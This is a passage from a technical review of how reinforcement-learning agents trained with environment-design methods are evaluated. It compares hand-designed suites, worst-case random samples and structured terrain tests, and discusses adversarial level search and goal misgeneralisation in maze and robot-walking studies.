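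*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) first identifies features of an environment that are associated with failure, such as how visible the target is to a navigation agent. The method picks the feature with the largest gap in success rate, builds new environments in the range where the agent tends to fail, and runs the frozen policy five times in each. It keeps the environments with two or three successes for further training. Testers could borrow the feature analysis, because "fails when the target is hidden" is easier to act on than a list of failed levels. They would have to drop the final filter, since it discards the levels that the agent never solves.

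Searches often return many versions of the same failure. MADRID, a method in Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), avoids this when testing pre-trained agents in a football video game. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps separate archive entries for each cell. In each round, it changes a stored level slightly and saves the result if the agent does worse on it than on the archived one. The archive then maps the agent's weaknesses across the pitch, and one failure it found involves the offside rule. Someone testing agents in mazes could build a similar archive, with cells defined by the number of walls and the length of the shortest path.

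### Impossible and unrealistic levels

A search that minimises the agent's reward will find an impossible level if it can. Checking that a path to the goal exists removes impossible mazes, but in other environments it is less clear whether a low score is due to the agent or the level.

Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) ran into this difficulty in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a game where four agents harvest resources. The agents' average reward was 0.61, but it fell to 0.05 in a world found by the search. Resources in this game grow back faster when other resources are nearby, and the search had spread them out, which removed this bonus. Perfect agents would probably also have earned less in that world, so the drop of more than 90 per cent overstates the agents' failure.

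Searching for high regret instead of low reward avoids impossible levels in principle. Testers usually can't calculate regret exactly, but they can replace the best possible return with that of a reference policy. MADRID does this with a set of reference policies. If one of them does well on a level where the tested agent does badly, the agent could have done better. However, such a search misses any solvable levels where all the reference policies fail too.

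A planning program can also serve as the reference, but the comparison may be unfair to the agent. A planner that sees the whole maze may reach the goal in 100 steps, while an agent that sees only five cells ahead has to explore and may run out of time however well it plays. If a reference policy with the same view and time limit as the agent reaches the goal, that is stronger evidence that the agent's failure was avoidable.

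Solvable levels can still be unrealistic. Everett and colleagues try to prevent this by training a generative model on worlds from a hand-written generator, then searching only the worlds that the model can produce. In a racing game, they found a rare track with many sharp corners on which the agent consistently crashed, scoring 0.13, and a roughly rectangular one on which it scored 0.99. When they trained new agents on tracks with a crash rate above 0.5, the overall crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The reward also fell by 5 per cent because the agents drove more slowly. This suggests that many of the crashes were avoidable.

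A generative model can still produce odd worlds when a search pushes it towards settings that were rare in its training data. Uesato and colleagues are stricter and test only cases drawn directly from the original distribution. In the humanoid task, they draw 10,000 poses and test only the one with the highest predicted risk. The generator can therefore produce every failure they find, but extremely rare levels are hard to reach. Their method also excludes levels that the generator never makes, which may be needed to expose goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

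### Comparing agents fairly

Levels found by searching against one agent are biased against it. Suppose agents A and B each always fail on 1 per cent of levels, with no overlap, and solve all the others. A search against A returns 100 of its failures. On those levels A scores 0 and B scores 1, although the agents are equally reliable, and a search against B would reverse the result. If B also failed on half of A's failures, as can happen when agents share weaknesses, B would still score 0.5 to A's 0.

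The usual remedy is to search against each agent separately, with the same algorithm and budget of episodes. As in the CVaR protocol, the final scores should come from new episodes on the worst levels found for each agent. Repeating the search several times shows how much the result depends on where each search started.

Equal search budgets don't guarantee equally effective searches. A failure predictor learns from an agent's training records, which differ between methods. DR's records cover the generator's levels evenly, while PLR's are concentrated on levels that were hard for the agent at the time. If the predictor is more accurate for one agent than the other, that agent could look less robust only because its failures were easier to find.

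*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) gives direct evidence that searches can miss failures. It measures models' prediction error, so its figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with maze agents. In an early version of one environment, searching against each model individually found an average worst error of 1.13, while a search across models found 3.11 for the same models. This version had abrupt changes built in. For example, moving an object slightly also changed its colour in a seemingly random way, so a small step towards a worse case could undo the search's progress. In the final, smoother environment, the two figures were much closer, at 1.77 and 2.16.

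One extra wall can also change a maze abruptly by closing the shortest route and forcing a long detour. A sensible precaution is to pool the levels from all the searches, run every agent on all of them and report each agent's worst results. The levels found against B may then reveal a failure that the search against A missed. The scores will depend on which agents are in the study, so a later study that adds an agent has to test the old ones again on the enlarged pool.

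A search may find no failures because the search itself is weak. Kohli and colleagues point out that many image classifiers appeared robust until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to essentially zero. A tester can check for this by first running the search on an agent with a known weakness, such as one trained without any levels that require backtracking. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

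## Do the tests choose different winners?

Researchers mostly run these tests to compare training methods. If hand-designed suites ranked methods in the same order as the alternatives, the suites' other flaws would matter less. Rutherford et al., Monette et al. and Furelos-Blanco et al. all tested agents on both hand-designed levels and the worst levels of a random sample. Gilewicz et al. used no hand-designed levels, but they report the average score over a random sample and the score on its worst quarter for 14 methods on five robots.

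The most serious disagreement between two tests is a reversal, where one method reliably wins on the first test and reliably loses on the second. A researcher who relies on the wrong test then picks the worse method. The disagreement is less serious if the methods tie on one test and separate on the other, but a tie can still mislead because chance can put the worse method ahead. Suppose method A's true average on a suite is 0.02 higher than B's, and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.04, about what Coward and colleagues' ten training runs gave. B will then come out ahead in about 31 per cent of studies. The leader can therefore differ between two tests by chance alone.

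### Minigrid mazes

Rutherford and colleagues trained ten agents per method with DR, SFL, and the standard and robust versions of PLR and ACCEL. On the hand-designed mazes from JaxUED, most methods performed about equally well. On the worst of 10,000 random mazes, SFL clearly beat all the others. It also had the highest average over the whole sample, but only by a small margin. These results do not contradict one another, but the hand-designed mazes did not reveal the differences between methods that appeared on the worst levels.

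But SFL's lead depends on the generator. It disappeared when mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, and the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL did slightly better than the rest at low values of α. If the original generator draws the number of walls evenly from 0 to 60, about half its mazes have 30 walls or fewer, so SFL's advantage must come mainly from the denser half. There is little reason to prefer SFL to plain DR for an agent that will only face sparse mazes.

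Monette and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different winner. Their method, NCC, learns how often to train on each level in a stored set, and it can score levels by regret or learnability. In Minigrid, unlike their other environments, they could use true regret instead of an approximation. They compared NCC with DR, PLR and SFL, training ten agents per method. NCC improved the results on the holdout mazes, but the learning curves overlapped so much that they published a bar chart instead. On the worst random mazes, NCC with regret strongly outperformed every other method, including SFL.

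### JaxNav robots

The hand-designed levels worked better as a test in JaxNav with one robot, where SFL led both on these levels and on the worst levels of the random sample, with ten agents per method. The only method that matched SFL on both tests had an unrealistic advantage, because Rutherford and colleagues let it train only on solvable levels.

Every method had a similar average over all 10,000 random levels, so the short hand-designed list separated the methods better than that average did. This can happen when most random levels are easy. Suppose two agents always succeed on 95 per cent of levels, but on the remaining 5 per cent one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Their average success rates over the sample would be 99 and 97 per cent. On a hand-designed list made up entirely of such hard levels, their success rates would be 80 and 40 per cent.

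A suite of hard levels can thus roughly substitute for the worst share of a sample, as long as the designers guess correctly what agents find hard. This may have been easier in JaxNav than in Minigrid. Rutherford and colleagues observed that the JaxNav levels with the most left to learn had many turns and close obstacles rather than long routes, and a person can see a tight turn on a map. The Minigrid suite relies more on long routes through labyrinths, and the worst random mazes may be hard for other reasons.

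SFL also did significantly better on the worst JaxNav levels when the researchers changed the generator to lower the maximum share of the map covered by walls from 60 to 30 per cent. They explain that steering a robot past even a few obstacles can be difficult, whereas the difficulty of a Minigrid maze depends heavily on how many walls it has.

Monette and colleagues left out the single-robot version because they considered it saturated, so the clearest agreement between a hand-designed suite and the worst random levels comes from a single study.

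The tests also had the same winner when several robots shared a map. Rutherford and colleagues trained five policies per method with four robots. SFL beat all the other methods on 100 random maps, each with four robots, and on a hand-designed set with one, two, four or ten robots. The agreement is more impressive because the hand-designed set included numbers of robots that the policies had not trained with. But both results are averages, so they don't show whether the hand-designed set and the worst random maps would have the same winner. With only 100 random maps, the choice of maps alone could also give each method's average a standard error of up to 0.05.

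### XLand-Minigrid and Craftax

Agreement in these two environments is weaker evidence for hand-designed levels than it appears, because neither environment's ordinary test uses them. XLand-Minigrid's test takes an average over held-out, program-generated tasks. Craftax's test levels come from the same distribution that DR trains on. The comparison is therefore between the average and the worst part of a random sample.

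In XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues trained five agents per method and found that SFL beat PLR and DR on both measures. They left out ACCEL because the tasks come from a fixed bank, so ACCEL would have nothing to edit. Monette and colleagues trained ten agents per method and found that NCC did considerably better than earlier methods on the ordinary test, but only when it scored levels by learnability. Results on the worst levels were roughly the same.

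In Craftax, Monette and colleagues used a version of learnability that works with graded scores. With this version, NCC and SFL performed similarly, and both beat the strongest earlier UED method, a version of PLR. The worst-level results again roughly matched the ordinary ones, so a researcher choosing a method for either environment would have made the same choice without the worst-level test.

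### Levels combined with instructions

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* reports both tests for agents that receive a Minigrid level and an instruction. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained five agents per method and tested each ten times on every problem. PLR⊥ and ACCEL performed about equally well on the 150 hand-designed problems by the end of training, although ACCEL had improved faster early on. Their averages over a large random sample were also similar, but ACCEL did better on the worst part of that sample. DR did badly on both tests because few of its training problems were solvable.

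The tie on the hand-designed problems may partly reflect the researchers' use of the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few unusual runs, but it also discards the worst failures. Suppose one agent scores 0 on a fifth of the problems, another scores 0.5 on the same fifth, and both score 0.9 on the rest. Their ordinary means are 0.72 and 0.82, but both have an interquartile mean of 0.9. The hand-designed problems might have separated ACCEL from PLR⊥ if the researchers had averaged the lowest scores instead.

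This comparison did not include SFL or NCC, so worst-level tests also tend to break ties between other methods. The result still favours the researchers' own work, since they had designed new ways for ACCEL to edit instructions as well as levels.

### Walking robots

Gilewicz and colleagues put a method in a robot's top group if it has the best average or is not significantly below the best. On four of the five robots, every method in the top group on the worst quarter of random levels was also in the top group on the average. This comparison uses levels at a quarter of full difficulty and five agents per method.

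The full rankings agree even more closely than the top groups do. For these four robots, the table gives the leader on each measure and the rank correlation between the two orderings of all 14 methods, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical.

| Robot | Highest average | Highest on worst quarter | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | 0.96 |
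| Unitree Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | ACCEL-LP, 63.7% | 0.98 |
| Unitree Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1% | Terrain-CL, 28.9% | 1.00 |
| Barkour vB | Terrain-CL, 60.1% | Terrain-CL, 51.9% | 0.99 |

ACCEL-grow is a version of ACCEL that also makes stored terrains more extreme, and ACCEL-LP favours terrains on which the agent's return has recently risen. Terrain-CL, which comes from ordinary robotics practice, makes a terrain harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it covers too little ground.

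Some of this agreement is built in, because the worst quarter contributes to the average. On W01-TEK, the worst quarter was barely harder than the rest, so the two measures were likely to agree. A quarter of the sample is also too large a share to reveal rare failures.

At full difficulty, scores on the worst quarter separated two methods that had almost the same average. SFL and ACCEL-SFL, which both favour levels with high learnability, averaged 40.3 and 40.5 per cent on W01-TEK but scored 18.3 and 23.6 per cent on the worst quarter. That gap is large compared with the variation between training runs. ACCEL-SFL starts from nearly flat terrain and edits it, while SFL draws its levels from the full range. Terrain-CL led on both measures, so the extra test didn't change the winner.

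Spot is the exception among the robots, and all 14 averages for it were close together. PAIRED with two-way cloning had the highest average, 17.9 per cent, compared with 17.1 per cent for PAIRED with one-way cloning. But one-way cloning scored higher on the worst quarter, with 12.5 per cent compared with 11.8 per cent. Applying the benchmark's significance test to these rounded figures gives p-values of about 0.003 for the difference in averages and 0.03 for the difference on the worst quarter.

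This is the nearest thing to a real reversal in these results, but it is weak. Neither gap reaches one percentage point. Each robot has 91 possible pairs of methods, and the significance test doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a result like this could easily arise by chance. The rankings disagree much more when the test levels come from a different source. On three of the five robots, the method that leads on random levels does not lead on structured terrain.

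### Agreement across the studies

The next table combines the comparisons. "Tie broken" means that leading methods scored the same or nearly the same on the ordinary test but clearly differently on the worst levels.

| Study and environment | Agents per method | Ordinary test | Worst random levels | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rutherford and colleagues, Minigrid | 10 | Hand-designed: most methods level | SFL leads | Tie broken |
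| Rutherford and colleagues, Minigrid with at most 30 walls | 10 | Hand-designed: most methods level | Methods nearly level | Agree |
| Rutherford and colleagues, JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Hand-designed: SFL leads | SFL leads | Agree |
| Rutherford and colleagues, JaxNav, several robots | 5 | Hand-designed: SFL leads | Average of 100 random maps instead: SFL leads | Agree |
| Rutherford and colleagues, XLand-Minigrid | 5 | Generated tasks: SFL leads | SFL leads | Agree |
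| Monette and colleagues, Minigrid | 10 | Hand-designed: results close, NCC improves on earlier methods | NCC with regret leads clearly | Tie broken |
| Monette and colleagues, XLand-Minigrid | 10 | Generated tasks: NCC with learnability leads | Roughly the same | Agree |
| Monette and colleagues, Craftax | 10 | Random levels: NCC and SFL lead together | Roughly the same | Agree |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, levels with instructions | 5 | Hand-designed: ACCEL and PLR⊥ level | ACCEL leads | Tie broken |
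| Gilewicz and colleagues, four robots | 5 | Random levels: leader varies by robot | Same leader on each robot | Agree |
| Gilewicz and colleagues, Spot | 5 | Random levels: PAIRED with two-way cloning leads | It falls behind ACCEL and one-way cloning | Small disagreement |

Five of these comparisons involve hand-designed levels, not counting the repeat with fewer walls. In two, the same method wins on both tests. In the other three, the hand-designed levels do not separate methods that differ on the worst random levels. No method in these five comparisons reliably wins on the hand-designed levels while doing worse on the random sample.

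The main practical risk is therefore that a researcher overlooks a real improvement. Someone who saw most methods tie on the Minigrid suite could reasonably choose DR, the simplest method, and would get an agent that does worse on the hardest dense mazes. The five comparisons are not independent, though, because three come from one paper and two use the same kind of maze.

### How much depends on the number of training runs

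Ties are common partly because each study trains few agents. If two methods' scores vary equally between training runs, a standard significance test requires a gap between their mean scores of about 0.94 standard deviations with ten agents per method, or about 1.46 with five. Given the standard deviations in Coward and colleagues' results on the maze suite, the gap would have to be roughly 0.05 to 0.08 with ten agents, or 0.07 to 0.13 with five. More training runs might therefore have broken the tie between their methods without any change to the levels.

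Switching to the worst levels doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of runs, because the variation between runs can grow along with the gap between methods. In the Go1 results from Gilewicz and colleagues, ACCEL-LP led ACCEL by 10.3 points on average and by 13.6 points on the worst quarter. The standard deviation of ACCEL's scores also rose, from 4.7 to 6.3 points, so the evidence for a difference was about equally strong on both measures. On W01-TEK, however, the worst levels gave much stronger evidence of a difference between SFL and ACCEL-SFL.

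### Tuning and computing time

Rutherford and colleagues chose the settings of the underlying learning algorithm to make DR work well, then used them for every method. This should have helped DR if it helped any method. They also used fewer tuning runs for SFL than for PLR or ACCEL on JaxNav, so a larger tuning budget can't explain SFL's win. They based their choice of settings on three training runs each for JaxNav and Minigrid, and on one for XLand-Minigrid. With so few runs, a method can get poor settings by chance.

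Some of SFL's lead in JaxNav with several robots could be due to longer computing time. In that setting, the researchers gave every method the same number of updates, and on the same type of graphics card an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18. For JaxNav with one robot and for XLand-Minigrid, they gave SFL fewer updates to make up for the time spent searching for levels.

The Minigrid comparison by Monette and colleagues has a similar weakness. A training run took about 62 minutes for NCC with regret and 28 minutes for SFL, although the two ran on different servers. Monette and colleagues also largely reused earlier settings for the existing methods. New settings or longer training for those methods might narrow NCC's lead on the worst levels.

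### A test introduced with its winner

Rutherford and colleagues introduced the worst-level protocol, the SFL method and the JaxNav environment in the same paper. Researchers who develop a test and a method together can easily favour the method without meaning to, because they can see the results while making many small choices about the test. The maximum number of walls is one such choice, and the paper's own check with fewer walls shows that whether SFL wins in Minigrid depends on it.

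The protocol also suits SFL, because both search thousands of levels from the same generator for ones the agent does not reliably solve. ACCEL trains partly on edited levels, which the generator may rarely produce, and skill on those levels adds little to its score in this test. The result is fair if the goal is robustness on the generator's levels, but it does not establish that SFL is more robust elsewhere.

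Later results are somewhat reassuring about the protocol. SFL did not win the Minigrid test by Monette and colleagues, although three members of that team, including Rutherford, were also on the first team. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used the protocol to compare versions of DR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL, which are all older than the protocol. In both papers, however, the test again favoured a method that the researchers had developed or extended.

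Gilewicz and colleagues had less stake in the result, because they were comparing existing methods and variants of them. Their version of SFL scored below the best method on the worst quarter of levels for three robots: 86.4 against 91.2 per cent on W01-TEK, 39.9 against 63.7 on Go1, and 19.4 against 51.9 on Barkour. This is limited evidence against SFL, because their version keeps a long-lived store of levels, while the original regularly builds a new one. But it does show that a worst-level test does not automatically favour training on levels with high learnability.

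## Does a sample from the training generator test generalisation?

The worst-level test separated methods that tied on hand-designed mazes, but it draws its levels from the same program that supplied the training levels. The generator is arbitrary, and critics can also object that the test only measures performance on levels like those used in training, an objection that a larger sample would not answer.

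With DR, a sampled test almost entirely repeats what training already measures. Nearly every training maze is new to the agent, so the success rate on the latest batch estimates the test score. With PLR and SFL, the test also checks whether skill on the levels they select carries over to the generator's ordinary output.

A test sampled from the training distribution can still be difficult. Gilewicz and colleagues test on random terrains that, at full difficulty, come from exactly the distribution DR trains on, yet DR scored significantly below the best method on all five robots. A sampled test is therefore informative about training methods, even if it covers only a narrow kind of generalisation.

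### Seeds and controllable factors

Kirk and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing levels. In a seed-based environment, the researcher supplies a number and the program returns a level, but the researcher cannot choose what the level contains. In a controllable environment, the researcher sets properties such as the number of objects or the strength of gravity. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 rely at least partly on seeds.

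If seeds are the only control, experiments can vary only the number of training levels. Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games, normally allows 200 training levels and then tests on the full distribution. An agent can memorise 200 levels, so this test can reveal a real generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues think a test checks for little beyond memorisation if the agent trains on every seed except a few held back for testing, as in the sampled maze test. They would still like such tests to become standard throughout reinforcement learning, because the older habit of testing agents on their training levels is worse.

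Controllable factors allow more specific tests. In an example from the survey, an agent trains in a simulation where either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The tester can then choose among three kinds of test:

| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation: the agent trained on this combination |
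| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: each value is familiar, but the pair is new |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is outside the training range |

Someone testing agents on mazes could do the same with the number of walls and the length of the shortest path. If the training mazes had either many walls and a short path or few walls and a long path, a maze with many walls and a long path would test combinatorial interpolation. A maze with more walls than any in training would test extrapolation.

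Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary agent to extrapolate correctly to values it has not encountered in training. They think this requires something extra, such as built-in assumptions about how the environment varies. Failing an extrapolation test is therefore weaker evidence against a training method than failing an interpolation test. They recommend that future environments combine the two designs, with the researcher controlling the important factors and a random generator setting the rest. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a program generates the floor plans while the researcher controls the visual appearance.

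A study of maze-solving networks illustrates why it matters which factor a tester varies. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested two networks that take a picture of a whole maze and mark the shortest route. The networks learned from solved examples, not by reinforcement learning. Their training mazes were 9 × 9 and had no loops, and the route always started at a dead end.

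Both networks had perfect accuracy on new mazes of the kind they were trained on. DT-Net also solved every test maze at sizes up to 99 × 99, but this did not show that it had learned a general method. When the start could have more than one open neighbour, its accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell to 0.72, and the other network's fell to 0.94. Each test used 100 mazes, so DT-Net's drop is far too large to be sampling error.

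Mazes with loops also caused failures. DT-Net's answers matched those of a simple procedure called dead-end filling on 98.8 per cent of 143,000 mazes. The procedure blocks off dead ends until only the route remains, so it can't remove a loop. Adding a few mazes with loops to the training data raised overall accuracy sharply but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. A test on the original generator's mazes would have shown neither effect, however many mazes it included.

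### When the wrong goal earns a perfect score

Those networks failed to find the route, whereas in goal misgeneralisation an agent navigates competently to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse in random Procgen mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random positions, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

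No sample from the training generator could have revealed this. The generator always puts the cheese in the corner, so a policy that goes to the corner has the same success rate as one that goes to the cheese on every level it can produce. The two policies therefore have the same mean success rate, CVaR score and minimum success rate, and an adversarial search restricted to the generator's levels finds no difference between them. A hand-designed suite would reveal the problem only if its designer thought of moving the cheese.

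Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. In CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. After training with twice as many chests as keys, they tended to collect every key before opening the last chest, even in levels with twice as many keys as chests.

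It is debatable whether the training method is to blame. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the reward contains no information about which of the two goals the designer meant. In another experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases the researchers counted. Nothing in training made colour the wrong feature to follow, so the result was evidence of the agent's tendencies more than of any error. Anyone who plans to use an agent where the cheese can move still needs to know about such tendencies.

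In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured such tendencies in 108 agents. They trained the agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some of them on two goals in succession. They then placed all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects in mazes and ran each agent for 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 episodes in total. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training.

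The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young fitted one score to each object, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. A tester who tried only one pair of objects could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion. Testing every pair avoids that mistake, although Brown and Young still had to choose the colours and shapes.

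### When the revealing levels are rare

In the cheese experiment, the revealing levels were absent from training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when such levels are present but rare. It calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and still do badly at the intended goal.

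Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the best possible return on the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average and α ≤ ε, this policy counts as a success.

Minimising the maximum regret prevents high regret on rare levels if the agent sees the whole level. Such an agent could in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level is in training. The guarantee is weaker for agents with a partial view, because they cannot always avoid regret.

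Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner; in the second, it was usually on a dish; and the third had keys and chests. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, also tried 0 and 1, and tested the agents on 256 levels, most of them distinguishing.

Agents trained with DR pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, agents trained with PLR⊥ or ACCEL learned the intended goal when these levels made up 1 per cent of training, and some versions of these methods needed even fewer. Once either method finds a distinguishing level, it trains the agent on that level repeatedly. ACCEL was the most reliable method when the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly. When it estimated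 that return from earlier attempts, it did worse than DR in the chest mazes.

In both cheese mazes, every method scored well on ordinary levels at every value of α. A test made up mostly of ordinary levels would therefore have given DR and ACCEL nearly equal scores, hiding an advantage that minimax regret training is meant to provide.

Looking at the worst share of the sample helps if distinguishing levels are not too rare. Suppose an agent always fails on them and always solves the rest. A sample of 10,000 training levels would then give these scores on average:

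| Share of distinguishing levels | Expected number in the sample | Mean success rate | Worst 1 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 0.99 | about 0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent fails on 1 per cent of levels, the mean score looks excellent, but the worst-level score shows the problem. If it fails on 0.01 per cent, the sample may contain no failures at all, and a tester would probably dismiss a single failure as an oddity.

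Varying one factor deliberately is much more efficient. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting point of a single maze fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. A map of the returns showed where each agent could and could not find the cheese. They mapped only one agent per training setup, so the maps illustrate the failures but do not show how common they are.

### Walking robots on random and structured terrain

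The quadruped benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues is the best direct comparison of random levels with structured ones. It covers fourteen methods: three versions of DR, four of ACCEL, four of PAIRED, and one each of PLR⊥, SFL and Terrain-CL. Each method has five training runs on each of five robots, for a total of 350 runs. Each run lasts 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots. An attempt succeeds if the robot walks far enough without falling. The policy can't see the terrain, so it has to react to the ground through its own movements.

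The main random test uses the 2,048 levels at a quarter of full difficulty. The score on the structured suite is the average over its 28 combinations of terrain family and strength, each with 64 instances. The families compare with the full training range as follows, in sizes for a reference robot:

| Family | Strengths in the suite | Training range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stairs up | steps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | up to 5 cm |
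| Stairs down | steps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | up to 8 cm |
| Slopes up | 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees | up to 18 degrees |
| Slopes down | 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees | up to 20 degrees |
| Trenches | 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm wide | up to 6 cm |
| Waves | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | random bumps up to 10 cm |
| Random blocks | 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm | up to 6 cm |

Seven of the 28 combinations go beyond the training range, so they test extrapolation. Most of the rest are new mainly because they isolate one feature, whereas the training generator mixes slopes, steps, bumps, gaps and blocks, and so rarely produces a plain staircase.

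The next table gives the leading method on each test and its success rate on both tests. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two tests' rankings of all fourteen methods, calculated from the published scores.

| Robot | Leader on random levels (random, suite) | Leader on the suite (random, suite) | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow (91.2%, 59.0%) | ACCEL-grow (91.2%, 59.0%) | 0.82 |
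| Unitree Go1 | ACCEL-LP (64.0%, 40.4%) | Terrain-CL (62.3%, 45.8%) | 0.65 |
| Unitree Go2 | Terrain-CL (34.1%, 27.7%) | ACCEL (27.8%, 33.4%) | 0.75 |
| Barkour vB | Terrain-CL (60.1%, 42.8%) | SFL (31.1%, 45.2%) | 0.55 |
| Spot | PAIRED, two-way cloning (17.9%, 23.2%) | PAIRED, two-way cloning (17.9%, 23.2%) | 0.90 |

The top-ranked method changes on three of the five robots. On every robot except Spot, the ranking of the methods also changes much more under the suite than under the worst quarter of random levels.

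Some methods that score nearly the same on random levels differ clearly on the suite. On Go1, Terrain-CL solved 62.3 per cent of random levels and DR-easy, a version of DR that trains only on very mild terrain, solved 61.6 per cent. On the suite, Terrain-CL solved 45.8 per cent and DR-easy 38.6 per cent, a gap of 7.2 points. This is probably because DR-easy never trains above a tenth of full difficulty, where upward steps are at most half a centimetre high. Such training is probably enough for mild random levels but not for a real staircase.

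The ranking of ACCEL-LP and SFL also clearly reverses on Barkour. ACCEL-LP beat SFL on random levels by 59.0 per cent to 31.1, but SFL beat ACCEL-LP on the suite by 45.2 to 30.1. Both gaps are many times larger than their standard errors. None of the comparisons between hand-designed levels and worst random levels produced a reversal like this.

Choosing a method by its random-level score instead of its suite score would have lowered the suite score by only 5.4 points on Go1, 5.7 on Go2 and 2.4 on Barkour. Choosing by suite score would have lowered random-level success by 1.7 points on Go1 and 6.3 on Go2, but by 29 on Barkour. Structured terrain is therefore not a safe replacement for a random sample. Gilewicz and colleagues recommend reporting results on both.

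Differences in difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. At a quarter of full difficulty, random levels have upward steps of at most 1.25 cm and slopes of at most 5 degrees, much milder than most of the suite. At full difficulty, Terrain-CL leads on random levels for both Go1, with 19.1 per cent, and Barkour. Selecting the best method on these harder levels would therefore give the same result as selecting it on the suite for Go1, but not for Barkour.

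The random levels are also only roughly "in-distribution". A level at a quarter of full difficulty has all eight terrain settings close to flat, and such levels fill only 0.25⁸, or 1/65,536, of the range from which ordinary DR draws. An agent trained with DR therefore hardly ever sees levels this mild, so both tests are unfamiliar to it, though in different ways.

### Choosing the kind of level and drawing the instances

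Structured test families are a compromise between a hand-designed list of levels and a sample from the training generator. People choose the kind of level, and a program generates the individual levels.

This answers the objection about precision, because the standard error formula applies to independently drawn instances of a family. For one robot policy, the standard error from sampling 64 terrains at a single strength is at most 0.5/√64, or about 6 percentage points. The error in the average over the whole suite is much smaller.

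The calculation assumes that the instances differ. PerfectMaze builds a new layout each time, but the staircases in the robot suite have a fixed step height and width. Their 64 instances seem to differ mainly in the walking commands the robot receives, so they are repeated attempts at the same staircase. Varying the step width within each strength would have tested the robot on more staircases.

A tester can generate new levels from a family for each study, which also prevents developers from tuning to particular levels. Developers can still tune to the family, for example by adding stairs to the training terrain. Testing on new staircases would not reveal this, but testing on a family the developers had not anticipated might.

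Failures are easier to interpret when the strength of a terrain feature can be adjusted. Gilewicz and colleagues also increased one feature at a time on otherwise flat ground and recorded the largest size at which the robot succeeded half the time. For upward steps on Go1, this was 4.1 cm with Terrain-CL, 3.9 cm with ACCEL and 3.6 cm with SFL. An engineer can compare these figures with the steps a robot will meet, which is hard to do with an average over random terrain.

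A program can even choose the individual test levels. The maze generator *AMaze*, unrelated to the environment of that name in *minimax*, comes with a test set of 18 mazes in six categories. Its developers sampled 10,000 mazes, scored their complexity with a formula, and kept the least complex, the median and the most complex. The test set is as small as a hand-drawn one, but anyone can repeat the selection or criticise the formula.

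Someone still has to choose the families and their weights, and generating more instances doesn't make that choice less arbitrary. Four of the seven robot families are stairs or slopes, so they make up four-sevenths of the score. A suite with more trenches could have ranked the methods differently. Like hand-drawn levels, the families also cover only the difficulties their designers foresaw.

Defenders of sampled tests can accept these limits and reply that they at least specify the distribution their results apply to. Readers can then judge whether solvable mazes with 0 to 60 randomly placed walls resemble the mazes they care about. A structured family has the same advantage if its designers publish the program that generates the instances.

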